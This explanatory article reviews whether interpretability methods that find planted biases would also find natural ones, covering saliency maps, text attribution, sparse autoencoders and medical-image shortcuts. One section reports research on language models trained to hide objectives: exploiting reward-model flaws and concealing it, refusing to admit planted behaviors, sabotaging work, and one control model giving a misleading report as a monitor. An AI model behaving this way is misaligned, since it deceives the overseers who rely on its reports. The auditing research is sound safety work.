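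The task was also easier than real debugging. The tools were given the wrong class to target, while an engineer would have to consider all 1,000 classes. Participants knew that a trigger existed and only had to recognize it in a list. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn trojans especially strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

Newer tools are also designed to suggest the cue. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a method that splits a network's internal activity into separate concepts and uses gradients to pick out suspicious ones, without labels that identify the bias. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) searches for features that a network relies on for a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. This removes the need to inspect maps by hand, but someone must still know what unbiased data looks like.

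*DEXTER* (2025) generates images that show what a classifier looks for, together with a written explanation. In the paper's example, none of the classifier's five most important features for the class "dog sled" includes a sled. In its study, 100 people judged how well the generated images matched the features the classifier uses, which is easier than finding a bias they had not been told about.

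## What happens when the same tests are applied to language models?

On language models, planted-bias tests again show that no attribution method works best everywhere. Randomization tests show that some of the scores researchers use to judge explanations are almost as high when the model, or part of the explanation tool, is random.

### Planted words

A text classifier that judges movie reviews may learn to rely on a phrase such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the text. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted simpler cues of this type to find out which attribution methods would reveal them.

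They used single sentences from movie reviews, whole reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labeled toxic or harmless. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens such as #0 and #1 at random places, and labeled the copies by one of three rules:

- **Single token:** #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also in the text.
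- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are in the text, and the one that comes first sets the label.

The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules that involve a pair of tokens, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that neither token alone predicted the label.

To check whether a network relied on the cue, the researchers trained two networks of the same design, one on the enlarged dataset and one on the original. They tested both on new texts that all contained the cue and had labels set by the rule. The first network was right at least 99.7% of the time, while the second was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The first must therefore have used the planted tokens, since nothing else in those texts predicted the label. It also did the original task about as well as before, losing an average of no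 more than 0.6 percentage points on the original test data.

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that an explanation ranks at the top. If the cue has two tokens and the top two places always contain only one of them, precision is 0.50. The table shows the results for whole movie reviews on BERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word at a time.

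| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The gradient was the best method for BERT and the worst for the LSTM on ordered pairs. Success on the easiest cue was also a poor predictor of success on the others. On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time but only about a third of the tokens in the context rule.

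Implementation details mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient has a value for every number in BERT's representation of a token, so a tester has to combine these values into one score. The gradient scores in the table come from squaring the values, adding them up and taking the square root. Some researchers average the values instead, which lets positive and negative ones cancel. A token with the values 3 and −3 scores 4.2 by the first calculation and 0 by the second. With averaging, the gradient's precision on BERT dropped to between 0.34 and 0.46.

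The precision of integrated gradients depended on the baseline. On BERT, with a single planted token in whole reviews, precision was 0.59 with a baseline of zeros, 0.28 with BERT's padding token, and 0.99 with the token BERT uses for a hidden word. Explaining the class probability instead of the raw score lowered that 0.99 to 0.80. A paper that reports a result for "integrated gradients" on text is therefore reporting on one of many versions of the method.

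A precision near 0.5 on an ordered pair is hard to interpret. The first token is enough to determine the label, so a network might rely mostly on it, and a faithful explanation would then rank the second token lower. The protocol uses the network trained on the original data only to check accuracy, not as a control for the explanations, so some of the high scores could come from made-up tokens that would stand out even in that network. But on the same BERT network, one method ranked the planted token first 99% of the time and another 59%, so the tokens don't stand out in every explanation. Each network was trained only once, so small differences in the results may be chance.

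### Preferences when there is nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, studied where attribution methods point when the text contains no evidence. They made randomly labeled sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of periods and commas. They then trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on these sequences, using ten random seeds for each. The networks did about as well as guessing on new sequences.

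For each test sequence, the researchers recorded the token with the highest score. Without any bias, that token should be equally often in each of the 20 positions and equally often a period or a comma. They measured departures from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, where 0 means no difference and 1 is the maximum. Three comparisons help to locate the source of a bias:

- Comparing networks trained with different seeds shows how much depends on the seed.
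- Comparing the pooled results with an even distribution shows the total bias, from the network and the method together.
- Comparing one method with the others on the same networks shows what the method adds.

On BERT, the gradient had the strongest preference for certain positions. Its distance from an even distribution was 0.39 to 0.53 on the three artificial datasets, compared with 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients. On ModernBERT, the gradient strongly favored the start of the strings of periods and commas (0.66) but had almost no preference on strings of varied punctuation (0.05). On every dataset, ModernBERT's explanations had, on average, no more position bias than BERT's but more bias toward particular tokens.

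The methods explained the same networks, so the differences between their results can't come from the networks. The gradient could still be right, because it measures sensitivity, and a network trained on random labels may really be more sensitive to its first token. Kamp and colleagues suggest that a method that disagrees with the rest is more likely to be biased, because in all six combinations of network and dataset, the method furthest from the others was also the furthest from an even distribution of positions. This is partly automatic, since if most methods are close to even, a method that is far from even will also be far from them.

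Two standard faithfulness measures did not detect the gradient's bias. One removes the top-ranked token, and the other removes every other token. Both averaged about zero for nearly every method. Kamp and colleagues conclude that these measures can't detect such biases in a network that hasn't learned its task. The random labels alone would produce averages near zero, because even if removing a token changed every prediction a lot, the change would favor the assigned label only about half the time.

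On real text, the preferences were slight. Kamp and colleagues joined three sentences in all six possible orders and trained the networks to detect whether the sentences described causes and effects. Each sentence came first, second and last equally often, so the strongest evidence should be equally common in each position. BERT's explanations favored the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements, where the methods had to explain the absence of such statements. ModernBERT's explanations of those texts favored the three positions almost equally.

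### Sparse autoencoders on random models

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few patterns chosen from thousands. Researchers hope each pattern, called a feature, stands for one concept the model uses, such as legal terminology.

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers automate the work. One language model is given passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. The feature's interpretability score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

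Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea behind the parameter randomization test to this score in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained separate autoencoders on trained and random-weight versions of Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For one random version, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the originals. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's representation with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

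In many settings, the interpretability scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The random models scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, but the gap between them and the trained models narrowed at larger sizes.

A random network can produce interpretable features because it still responds consistently to its input. The word "file" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers transform that list without erasing it. An autoencoder can then learn a feature that is active on "file". The noise control breaks this link by giving "file" a different representation each time. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random networks may make structure in the input easier to extract, but they did not establish how much this contributes to the interpretable features in real language models.

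Participants in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, replied that the scores were similar because features for single tokens are the easiest to describe. They also cited a 2023 study in which Anthropic, an AI company, trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could not make much sense of the others.

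The current version of the paper by Heap and colleagues supports this reply. In it, they use entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. The entropy is 0 for a feature that is active only on "file" and higher for one that is active on many tokens. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to stay low. This measure therefore separates trained models from random ones when the interpretability score does not, but it can't replace that score because the noise control also had high entropy. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find something real in trained models.

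### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each data point a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained four autoencoder designs, setting for each how many features to look for and how many were active at once.

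In the more realistic setting, some features occurred far more often than others. All four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data (the explained variance), which researchers would usually consider good. But BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the others recovered almost none.

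TopK's success shows that the task was possible. In the realistic setting, designs with the same explained variance differed about fivefold in how many features they found. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, many different combinations add up to nearly the same point, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the point well without finding the right directions.

Korznikov and colleagues then moved to real language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B. An autoencoder has two halves, an encoder that decides which features are active and a decoder that stores each feature's direction. The researchers made three partly random versions:

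- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Frozen encoder:** the patterns that activate each feature are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can change, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

The partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability. On probing, which tests whether single features can identify concepts such as a positive review, they scored 0.69 against 0.72. On causal editing, which tests whether changing features can alter one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

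Most of these near-matches come from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds because it can still learn a good deal about the model. Gemma-2-2B's activity has 2,304 dimensions, and two unrelated directions in that space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, ignoring the sign. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can therefore still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.

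The fully frozen versions often did worse. In one comparison, their explained variance was 0.58 and 0.60, against 0.85 for a fully trained autoencoder, and the frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing. On probing, however, the frozen decoder matched the trained autoencoder's score of 0.70 at one setting. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will match any given concept by chance.

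Guided backpropagation failed the sanity checks for saliency maps because its output barely changed when the top layers were randomized. In these tests, the weakness is in the interpretability score. An autoencoder trained on a random model learns different features from one trained on a working model, but the score may not reflect the difference. The pointing game has a similar problem, since it would give a good mark to a map that merely redraws the main object. Korznikov and colleagues therefore present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of autoencoders in general.

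Later work supports their warning about reconstruction. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) compares dictionaries that autoencoders learn from different random seeds. When training compute was limited, reconstruction could look finished even though the dictionaries were hardly more alike than random ones. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a drawback of TopK, the design that did best on the artificial data. Allowing 128 active features instead of 32 improved reconstruction, but the chance that a rare feature stayed active when someone rephrased the text fell from 0.645 to 0.497.

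### Finding a hidden behavior

For chatbots, the closest equivalent to a planted-bias test is an auditing game. One group trains a model to have a hidden behavior, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that grade a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model, and three discovered its objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

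People can't play the same game twice, so Anthropic later gave it to an AI agent, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent succeeded in 13% of its attempts, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were essential to winning. But the researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may be too optimistic.

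A public copy of the model illustrates how much prior knowledge helps. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, knew which flaws to look for and found a sparse autoencoder feature that became active whenever the copy exploited one, for example by recommending a movie for no reason or adding pointless decimals to a number. In the original model, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry, so an investigator who didn't know the flaws might have overlooked it. They didn't run an auditing game to test this.

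AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. They cover 14 behaviors, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to the behavior. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers told it that a behavior existed but not which one. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

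| Tool the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| The target writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A second model supplies the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which adjusts the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

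The three best tools prompt the model and don't examine its internals. When the agent had to write the prompts for these tools itself, it did no better than with chat alone, so the benefit came from trying many varied prompts automatically.

Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity helped only with the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had been trained less strongly not to confess. The tools raised the average success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the hardest models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The ranking of the tools therefore depends on how the researchers planted the behavior.

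A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the agent. In one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, because features about regulation gave it a topic to ask about. But when a model cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to programming problems, and the agent asked only general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the agent has to pick out the relevant features without knowing what it is looking for. Someone who already suspects the answer can recognize the evidence much more easily, as with TCAV and the hospital tag.

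The results also depend on how a tool is implemented. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt the honesty-steering tool and tested it on the models trained with documents. Investigations succeeded about 83% to 91% of the time with the rebuilt tool, 35% to 39% with the original, and 42% to 44% without steering.

The success rates have no baseline for guessing. Without speaking to the model, an agent could list ten common chatbot faults, and flattery would probably be among them. Narrow training on one behavior may also leave traces that make that behavior easier to find. But some investigations may fail because the model doesn't reliably show its planted behavior. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models for this before using them, much as Adebayo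 and colleagues used the spurious score. To pass, a model had to show its behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the model it came from. Only seven passed. The main AuditBench results come from larger models, which all met the weaker requirement of showing their behavior more than the original model did.

Every AuditBench model has a planted behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two control models to check for such false positives. They trained three other models to sabotage work at Anthropic, but didn't train them to hide it. The auditor knew that sabotage was the suspected behavior, but not which of the five models had been trained to do it.

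An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and a report on each model. On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence disappeared in the averages and summaries. A human auditor who read the most suspicious conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each control. The controls also raised some suspicion, because they misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models and one gave a misleading report while acting as a monitor. Two controls are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

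## Does finding a planted cue show that a method would find a natural one?

Finding a planted cue is good evidence that a method would find a natural one only if the two are about equally easy to detect. A planted-bias test can't show that they are by itself, because the experimenter doesn't have a complete list of the natural cues.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this premise. Suppose an auditor plants 20 cues in a set of networks, and a method finds 16 of them, along with 4 natural cues that nobody knew about. The method's detection rate for planted cues is 16/20, or 0.8. If natural cues are just as easy to detect, the total number of natural cues is about

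4 / 0.8 = 5

and the method has missed only one. If the detection rate for natural cues is 0.2, the total is 4 / 0.2 = 20, and the method has missed 16. The auditor sees the same results in both cases. Ecologists use this arithmetic to estimate how many fish live in a lake from the share of tagged fish in a second catch, and they have to assume that tagged and untagged fish are equally easy to catch.

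The detection rate also determines how much an alarm is worth. In another invented example, 30% of networks rely on a natural cue, and the method raises a false alarm for 40% of the networks that don't. If s is the method's sensitivity, meaning the share of natural cues it detects, the probability that a network with an alarm relies on a cue is

0.3s / (0.3s + 0.7 × 0.4)

| Sensitivity to natural cues | Probability of reliance after an alarm | Probability of reliance after no alarm |
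|---|---|---|
| 80% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 30% | 30% |

With a sensitivity of 40%, an alarm is equally likely whether or not the network relies on a cue, so a clean result leaves the probability of reliance at 30%. An auditor who measured a sensitivity of 80% on planted cues and assumed it held for natural ones would think a clean result had lowered that probability to 12.5%.

### A tag on horse photographs

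One of the best-known natural cues is a tag naming the source of a photograph, found on some images in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on this collection, a deep network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognized horses well. The deep network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained the source tag.

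About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The photographs came from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried a copyright mark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organizers of the image-recognition challenge nor its participants noticed the tags for many years.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened that classifier's evidence for "horse" but barely changed the deep network's output. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

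This natural cue resembled a planted one in being small, easy to see and separate from the horse. Its frequency also fits the planted tests, since Hinns and Martens, who also used LRP, found that a planted watermark clearly stood out once 15% of the zebra photographs had it.

The deep network relied on a different natural cue. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the borders of each photograph, and for airplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding to recognize airplanes, which Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed when they inspected its maps for all 20 categories.

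They found it with SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), which looks for patterns across a whole dataset. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every image in a category, groups similar maps, and estimates from the data how many distinct groups there are. A person then examines the groups. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy separated four strategies:

- the horse and rider
- the tag in upright pictures
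- the tag in wide pictures
- hurdles and other riding scenery

One group of maps for the deep network's airplane pictures highlighted the pictures' borders. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network relied on the borders.

The padding was visible in the LRP maps from the start, but the people reading them missed it. If a planted-bias test scores maps by computer, its detection rate doesn't account for this kind of human error.

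### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks to find out what such networks rely on. As in the earlier work, the positive and negative images came from different sources. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis.

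DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect a problem before looking at any saliency maps, because the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from another dataset. Simpler networks lost as much, and so did networks tested only on positive X-rays in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the edges of the picture, and the outline of the heart. To look for possible cues in a second way, the researchers trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The generators changed the lungs, but they also frequently added or removed side markers and altered the borders.

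The researchers then tested some of these suspected cues. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of positive cases. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

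In both the horse and the COVID-19 studies, the maps only had to suggest a cue, and editing images confirmed it. False alarms are less harmful here because the follow-up experiment can expose them. But the experiment can't correct a miss, because researchers test only the cues they suspect.

Testing at another hospital doesn't solve this problem either. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patients' positions appeared in both datasets, and that networks trained on one dataset could recognize a patient's sex in the other. A network that relied on such cues could stay accurate at a new hospital without detecting the disease.

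### How natural cues differ from planted ones

The tag and the padding differ in visibility and location. Planted cues are usually more like the tag, partly because a tester needs a ground-truth mask, which is easier to draw around a tag than around a difference in brightness. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, maps matched the mask for a tag much better than the mask for a blurred background, although the study's similarity measure probably exaggerated the gap.

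A natural cue can be more or less strongly correlated with the label than a planted one. Many experimenters plant a cue in every image of one class, while the horse tag appeared in only a fifth of the horse pictures. But in the COVID-19 data, the source of an X-ray predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

Cues that overlap the real object are harder to deal with. If a map highlights a tag in the corner of a horse photo, a viewer can tell that it isn't highlighting the horse. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, point out that X-ray machines and hospitals differ in the contrast and sharpness of their images, and that signs of disease also consist of contrast and fine detail. A map that highlights the lungs would look right to a doctor whether the network relied on the disease or on the machine's contrast setting.

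Natural cues can also occur together. The COVID-19 networks could use side markers, arrows, borders and the patient's position, while most planted-bias tests use only one cue. In Kim and colleagues' simple artificial images, the relevant objects' share of the score fell for every method as the number of objects grew. Having several cues also makes it harder to confirm that a network uses any one of them. If a side marker and a border are each enough for a diagnosis, removing only the marker doesn't change the diagnosis, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the network ignores the marker.

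The last difference is whether anyone knows what to look for. In the 200-person study by Adebayo and colleagues, only one group's median rating rejected the biased network. That group knew that spurious cues were possible and used a tool that tested for them by name. The people who found the natural cues also had hints. DeGrave and colleagues had seen performance fall, and Lapuschkin and colleagues could compare two classifiers whose maps differed for the same photograph.

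### Known natural cues are the ones somebody found

The published examples can't show how often methods find natural cues, because a natural cue is published only after a person or a tool has found it. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the problems in PASCAL VOC went undetected for almost a decade and would probably still be unknown without methods such as LRP. If so, the horse tag shows that LRP can find a natural cue, but not how often it does. In the example with 4 natural cues, the literature would contain the same 4 whether the total was 5 or 20.

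A fair estimate would need natural cues that somebody discovered without the method under test, for example from hospital records or a drop in accuracy. The COVID-19 study comes closer because the researchers knew from the start that the positive and negative images came from different sources, but they still used saliency maps to decide which details to test.

Some of the examples listed as natural were planted. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* mentions huskies and wolves in snow alongside the horse tags, but Ribeiro and colleagues had picked those training photographs to create the bias.

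### Planting can make a cue too easy to find

Planting a behavior in a model can leave traces that would be absent if the model had acquired the same behavior in ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this for language models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow material such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice, or number sequences that make a model express a preference for cats.

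Minder and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning. They ran both on 10,000 ordinary web texts, subtracted one model's internal activity from the other's on the first five tokens, and averaged the differences. The average difference revealed the planted behavior even though the texts had nothing to do with it. When the researchers added that difference to the fine-tuned model's activity as it generated text, the output resembled its training material. For example, when they asked the model with the planted preference for cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

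An AI agent with access to these results identified the general topic of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. An agent with the activity differences identified it for 82% without sending any prompts of its own.

The traces probably come from overfitting. All the training texts share a topic, so a model can predict them better by representing that topic all the time. To test this, Minder and colleagues removed the average difference from the fine-tuned models' activity. The models then predicted their fine-tuning texts less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better.

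Mixing in even one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts clearly weakened the traces. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average grade never rose above the level for recognizing the general topic. In some cases the planted facts also became weaker, especially in one small Llama model, so the traces may have weakened partly because the model learned less. Training a model to be a general chatbot, which uses much more varied material, left little or no trace.

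These results affect what we can conclude from the audits of hidden behaviors, because many of those audits also use narrowly trained models. A tool that reads internal activity may do better on such a model than on one that learned the same behavior from varied training data. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set while checking that the model still learns the planted behavior.

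### A mathematical limit

No theorem can guarantee, for every network, that a method that finds planted cues will also find natural ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a limit for methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

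Suppose a user looks at the scores and decides whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a certain feature. Sensitivity is the probability of a correct "yes", and specificity is the probability of a correct "no", both for the least favorable network. For any rule the user could follow, the theorem gives

Specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Random guessing reaches the same limit. Someone who says "yes" 40% of the time regardless of the scores has a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.6. The second row of the earlier table has the same values, so the alarm there was worthless.

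A simple example shows where the limit comes from. Let t be the brightness of a tag, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 1 in the image, and compare three models:

f(t) = min(t, ½)

g(t) = t/2

h(t) = t(1 − t)

The outputs of f and g both rise from 0 to ½, so a complete method gives the tag a score of ½ in both. But dimming the tag slightly changes the output of g and not f. The output of h is 0 at both ends, so the tag gets a score of 0 even though dimming it slightly changes the output. The score depends on the whole difference from the baseline, while the user is asking about a small change near the image.

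This is a smaller problem for planted-bias tests, which usually examine what happens when someone removes the tag completely. For f and g, the score of ½ is correct for that change. The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about. But scores can also mislead about complete removal when features interact. If a tag and a horse are each enough for the answer "horse", SHAP gives each of them half the credit, but removing the tag alone doesn't change the answer.

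The theorem also covers every function that a flexible network could represent, and training may rarely produce the troublesome ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested five methods on trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP were little better than guessing at identifying the features to which the output was most sensitive. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on simple tabular data, but all five methods were close to guessing on images.

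The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature. A tag covers many pixels, and a method that is unreliable for single pixels may still highlight a whole tag. These results are therefore weak evidence about cues as large as a tag.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues relies on complex functions. The paper proves a different limit for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring groups of features instead of individual ones can avoid the problem.

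Bilodeau and colleagues suggest specifying the exact question and then running the model many times on altered inputs. With this approach, someone again has to suspect the cue first.

### Medical images between planted and natural

Some recent work on medical images uses cues that occur naturally but plants their correlation with the label. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* ranks blocks of an image by their attribution scores and compares the rankings from three networks: the one under audit, one trained on balanced data, and one trained to predict an attribute such as the patient's sex. If the audited network's ranking is similar to the sex-predicting network's, even after accounting for the balanced network's ranking, the audited network may be using sex as a shortcut.

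For chest X-rays, the researchers trained the audited network to detect fluid around the lungs. They chose 4,975 women with fluid and 4,975 men without it, but only 25 women without fluid and 25 men with it, so that sex correlated almost perfectly with the disease. Although the researchers created this correlation, signs of a patient's sex occur naturally in X-rays, and doctors may not be able to see which of them a network uses.

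For X-rays, the adjusted correlation between the audited network's ranking and the sex network's was between 0.76 and 0.92. It fell as the researchers added more exceptions to the pattern, so the measure followed the strength of the shortcut. The measure also distinguished networks that relied on a patient's sex from those that merely encoded it. The balanced networks' internal activity revealed sex almost as clearly as the biased networks' did, but the balanced networks relied on it much less.

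To test the locations, the researchers reduced each network's activity in the suspected regions and increased it in regions relevant to the task. They did this for X-rays and for photographs of faces, where the task was to recognize blond hair and the shortcut was gender. The table gives the accuracy for the subgroup on which each network did worst.

| Images and network | Before | After | After, with shuffled regions |
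|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 21% | 75% | 21% |
| Faces, Inception v3 | 17% | 38% | 27% |
| X-rays, ResNet-50 | 26% | 30% | 21% |
| X-rays, Inception v3 | 35% | 33% | 26% |

The method clearly found useful regions on faces, but there is little evidence that it did on X-rays. The researchers suggest that signs of a patient's sex are more spread out in an X-ray, and that fluid doesn't always appear in the same place.

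Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, because averaging over a whole dataset can hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. They grouped images with similar maps so that an auditor can examine each pattern separately. They tested this on five datasets and planted the correlation in all of them.

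As one check, they covered the suspected shortcut regions and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups. For a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) on chest X-rays, this narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points, while covering random regions widened it by 23.2. For a ResNet-50 on the same task, covering the suspected regions narrowed the gap by 5.9 points, but covering random regions narrowed it by almost as much, 5.7. On tissue slides, where the shortcut was the hospital that supplied the slide, covering the suspected regions widened the gap for both networks. Hospitals differ in staining and color over the whole slide, so no small region contains the cue.

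Both methods also require the auditor to name the attribute and have labels for it. Achara and colleagues suggest that other tools could propose attributes to test one at a time. Neither study tested its method on a correlation that was already in the data, so neither gives a detection rate for natural shortcuts.

Zhang and colleagues took this last step, although their method doesn't produce saliency maps. They randomly split 46,894 X-rays with no disease findings into two halves, changed the contrast or sharpness of one half, and trained a network, which they call a detective, to tell the halves apart. Since nothing else distinguished the halves, the network could only learn the planted change.

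Each detective had to pass two tests on COVID-19 X-rays from one hospital system, where positive and negative cases came from the same hospitals and months. In the first, it had to be unable to separate positive from negative cases on the unaltered images. The detectives' probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one was between 0.47 and 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the second, each detective had to separate the two classes after the researchers planted the cue in one of them, and each did so perfectly.

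They then applied the detectives to datasets in which they had planted nothing. The table gives the same probability for each.

| Dataset | Sharpness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC | 0.45 | 0.53 |

COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, was the only dataset whose network scored clearly higher on its own test images than on the other datasets. This COVID-19 network scored 1.00 on its own test images and 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three datasets. A network trained on the hospital system's X-rays scored 0.78 on its own and 0.75 to 0.79 on the others.

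This is good evidence that a detector trained on a planted cue can find a natural one of the same type. It doesn't prove that the COVIDx network relied on contrast or sharpness, because the dataset may contain other shortcuts, and Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain the network with these two corrected. The detectors also find only the types of cue that people planted.

### What software testers found

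Software testers face a similar problem. They want to know how many faults a set of tests would catch, but nobody has a complete list of the faults in a real program. So they often plant simple faults called mutants, such as by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or deleting a line, and count how many the tests detect.

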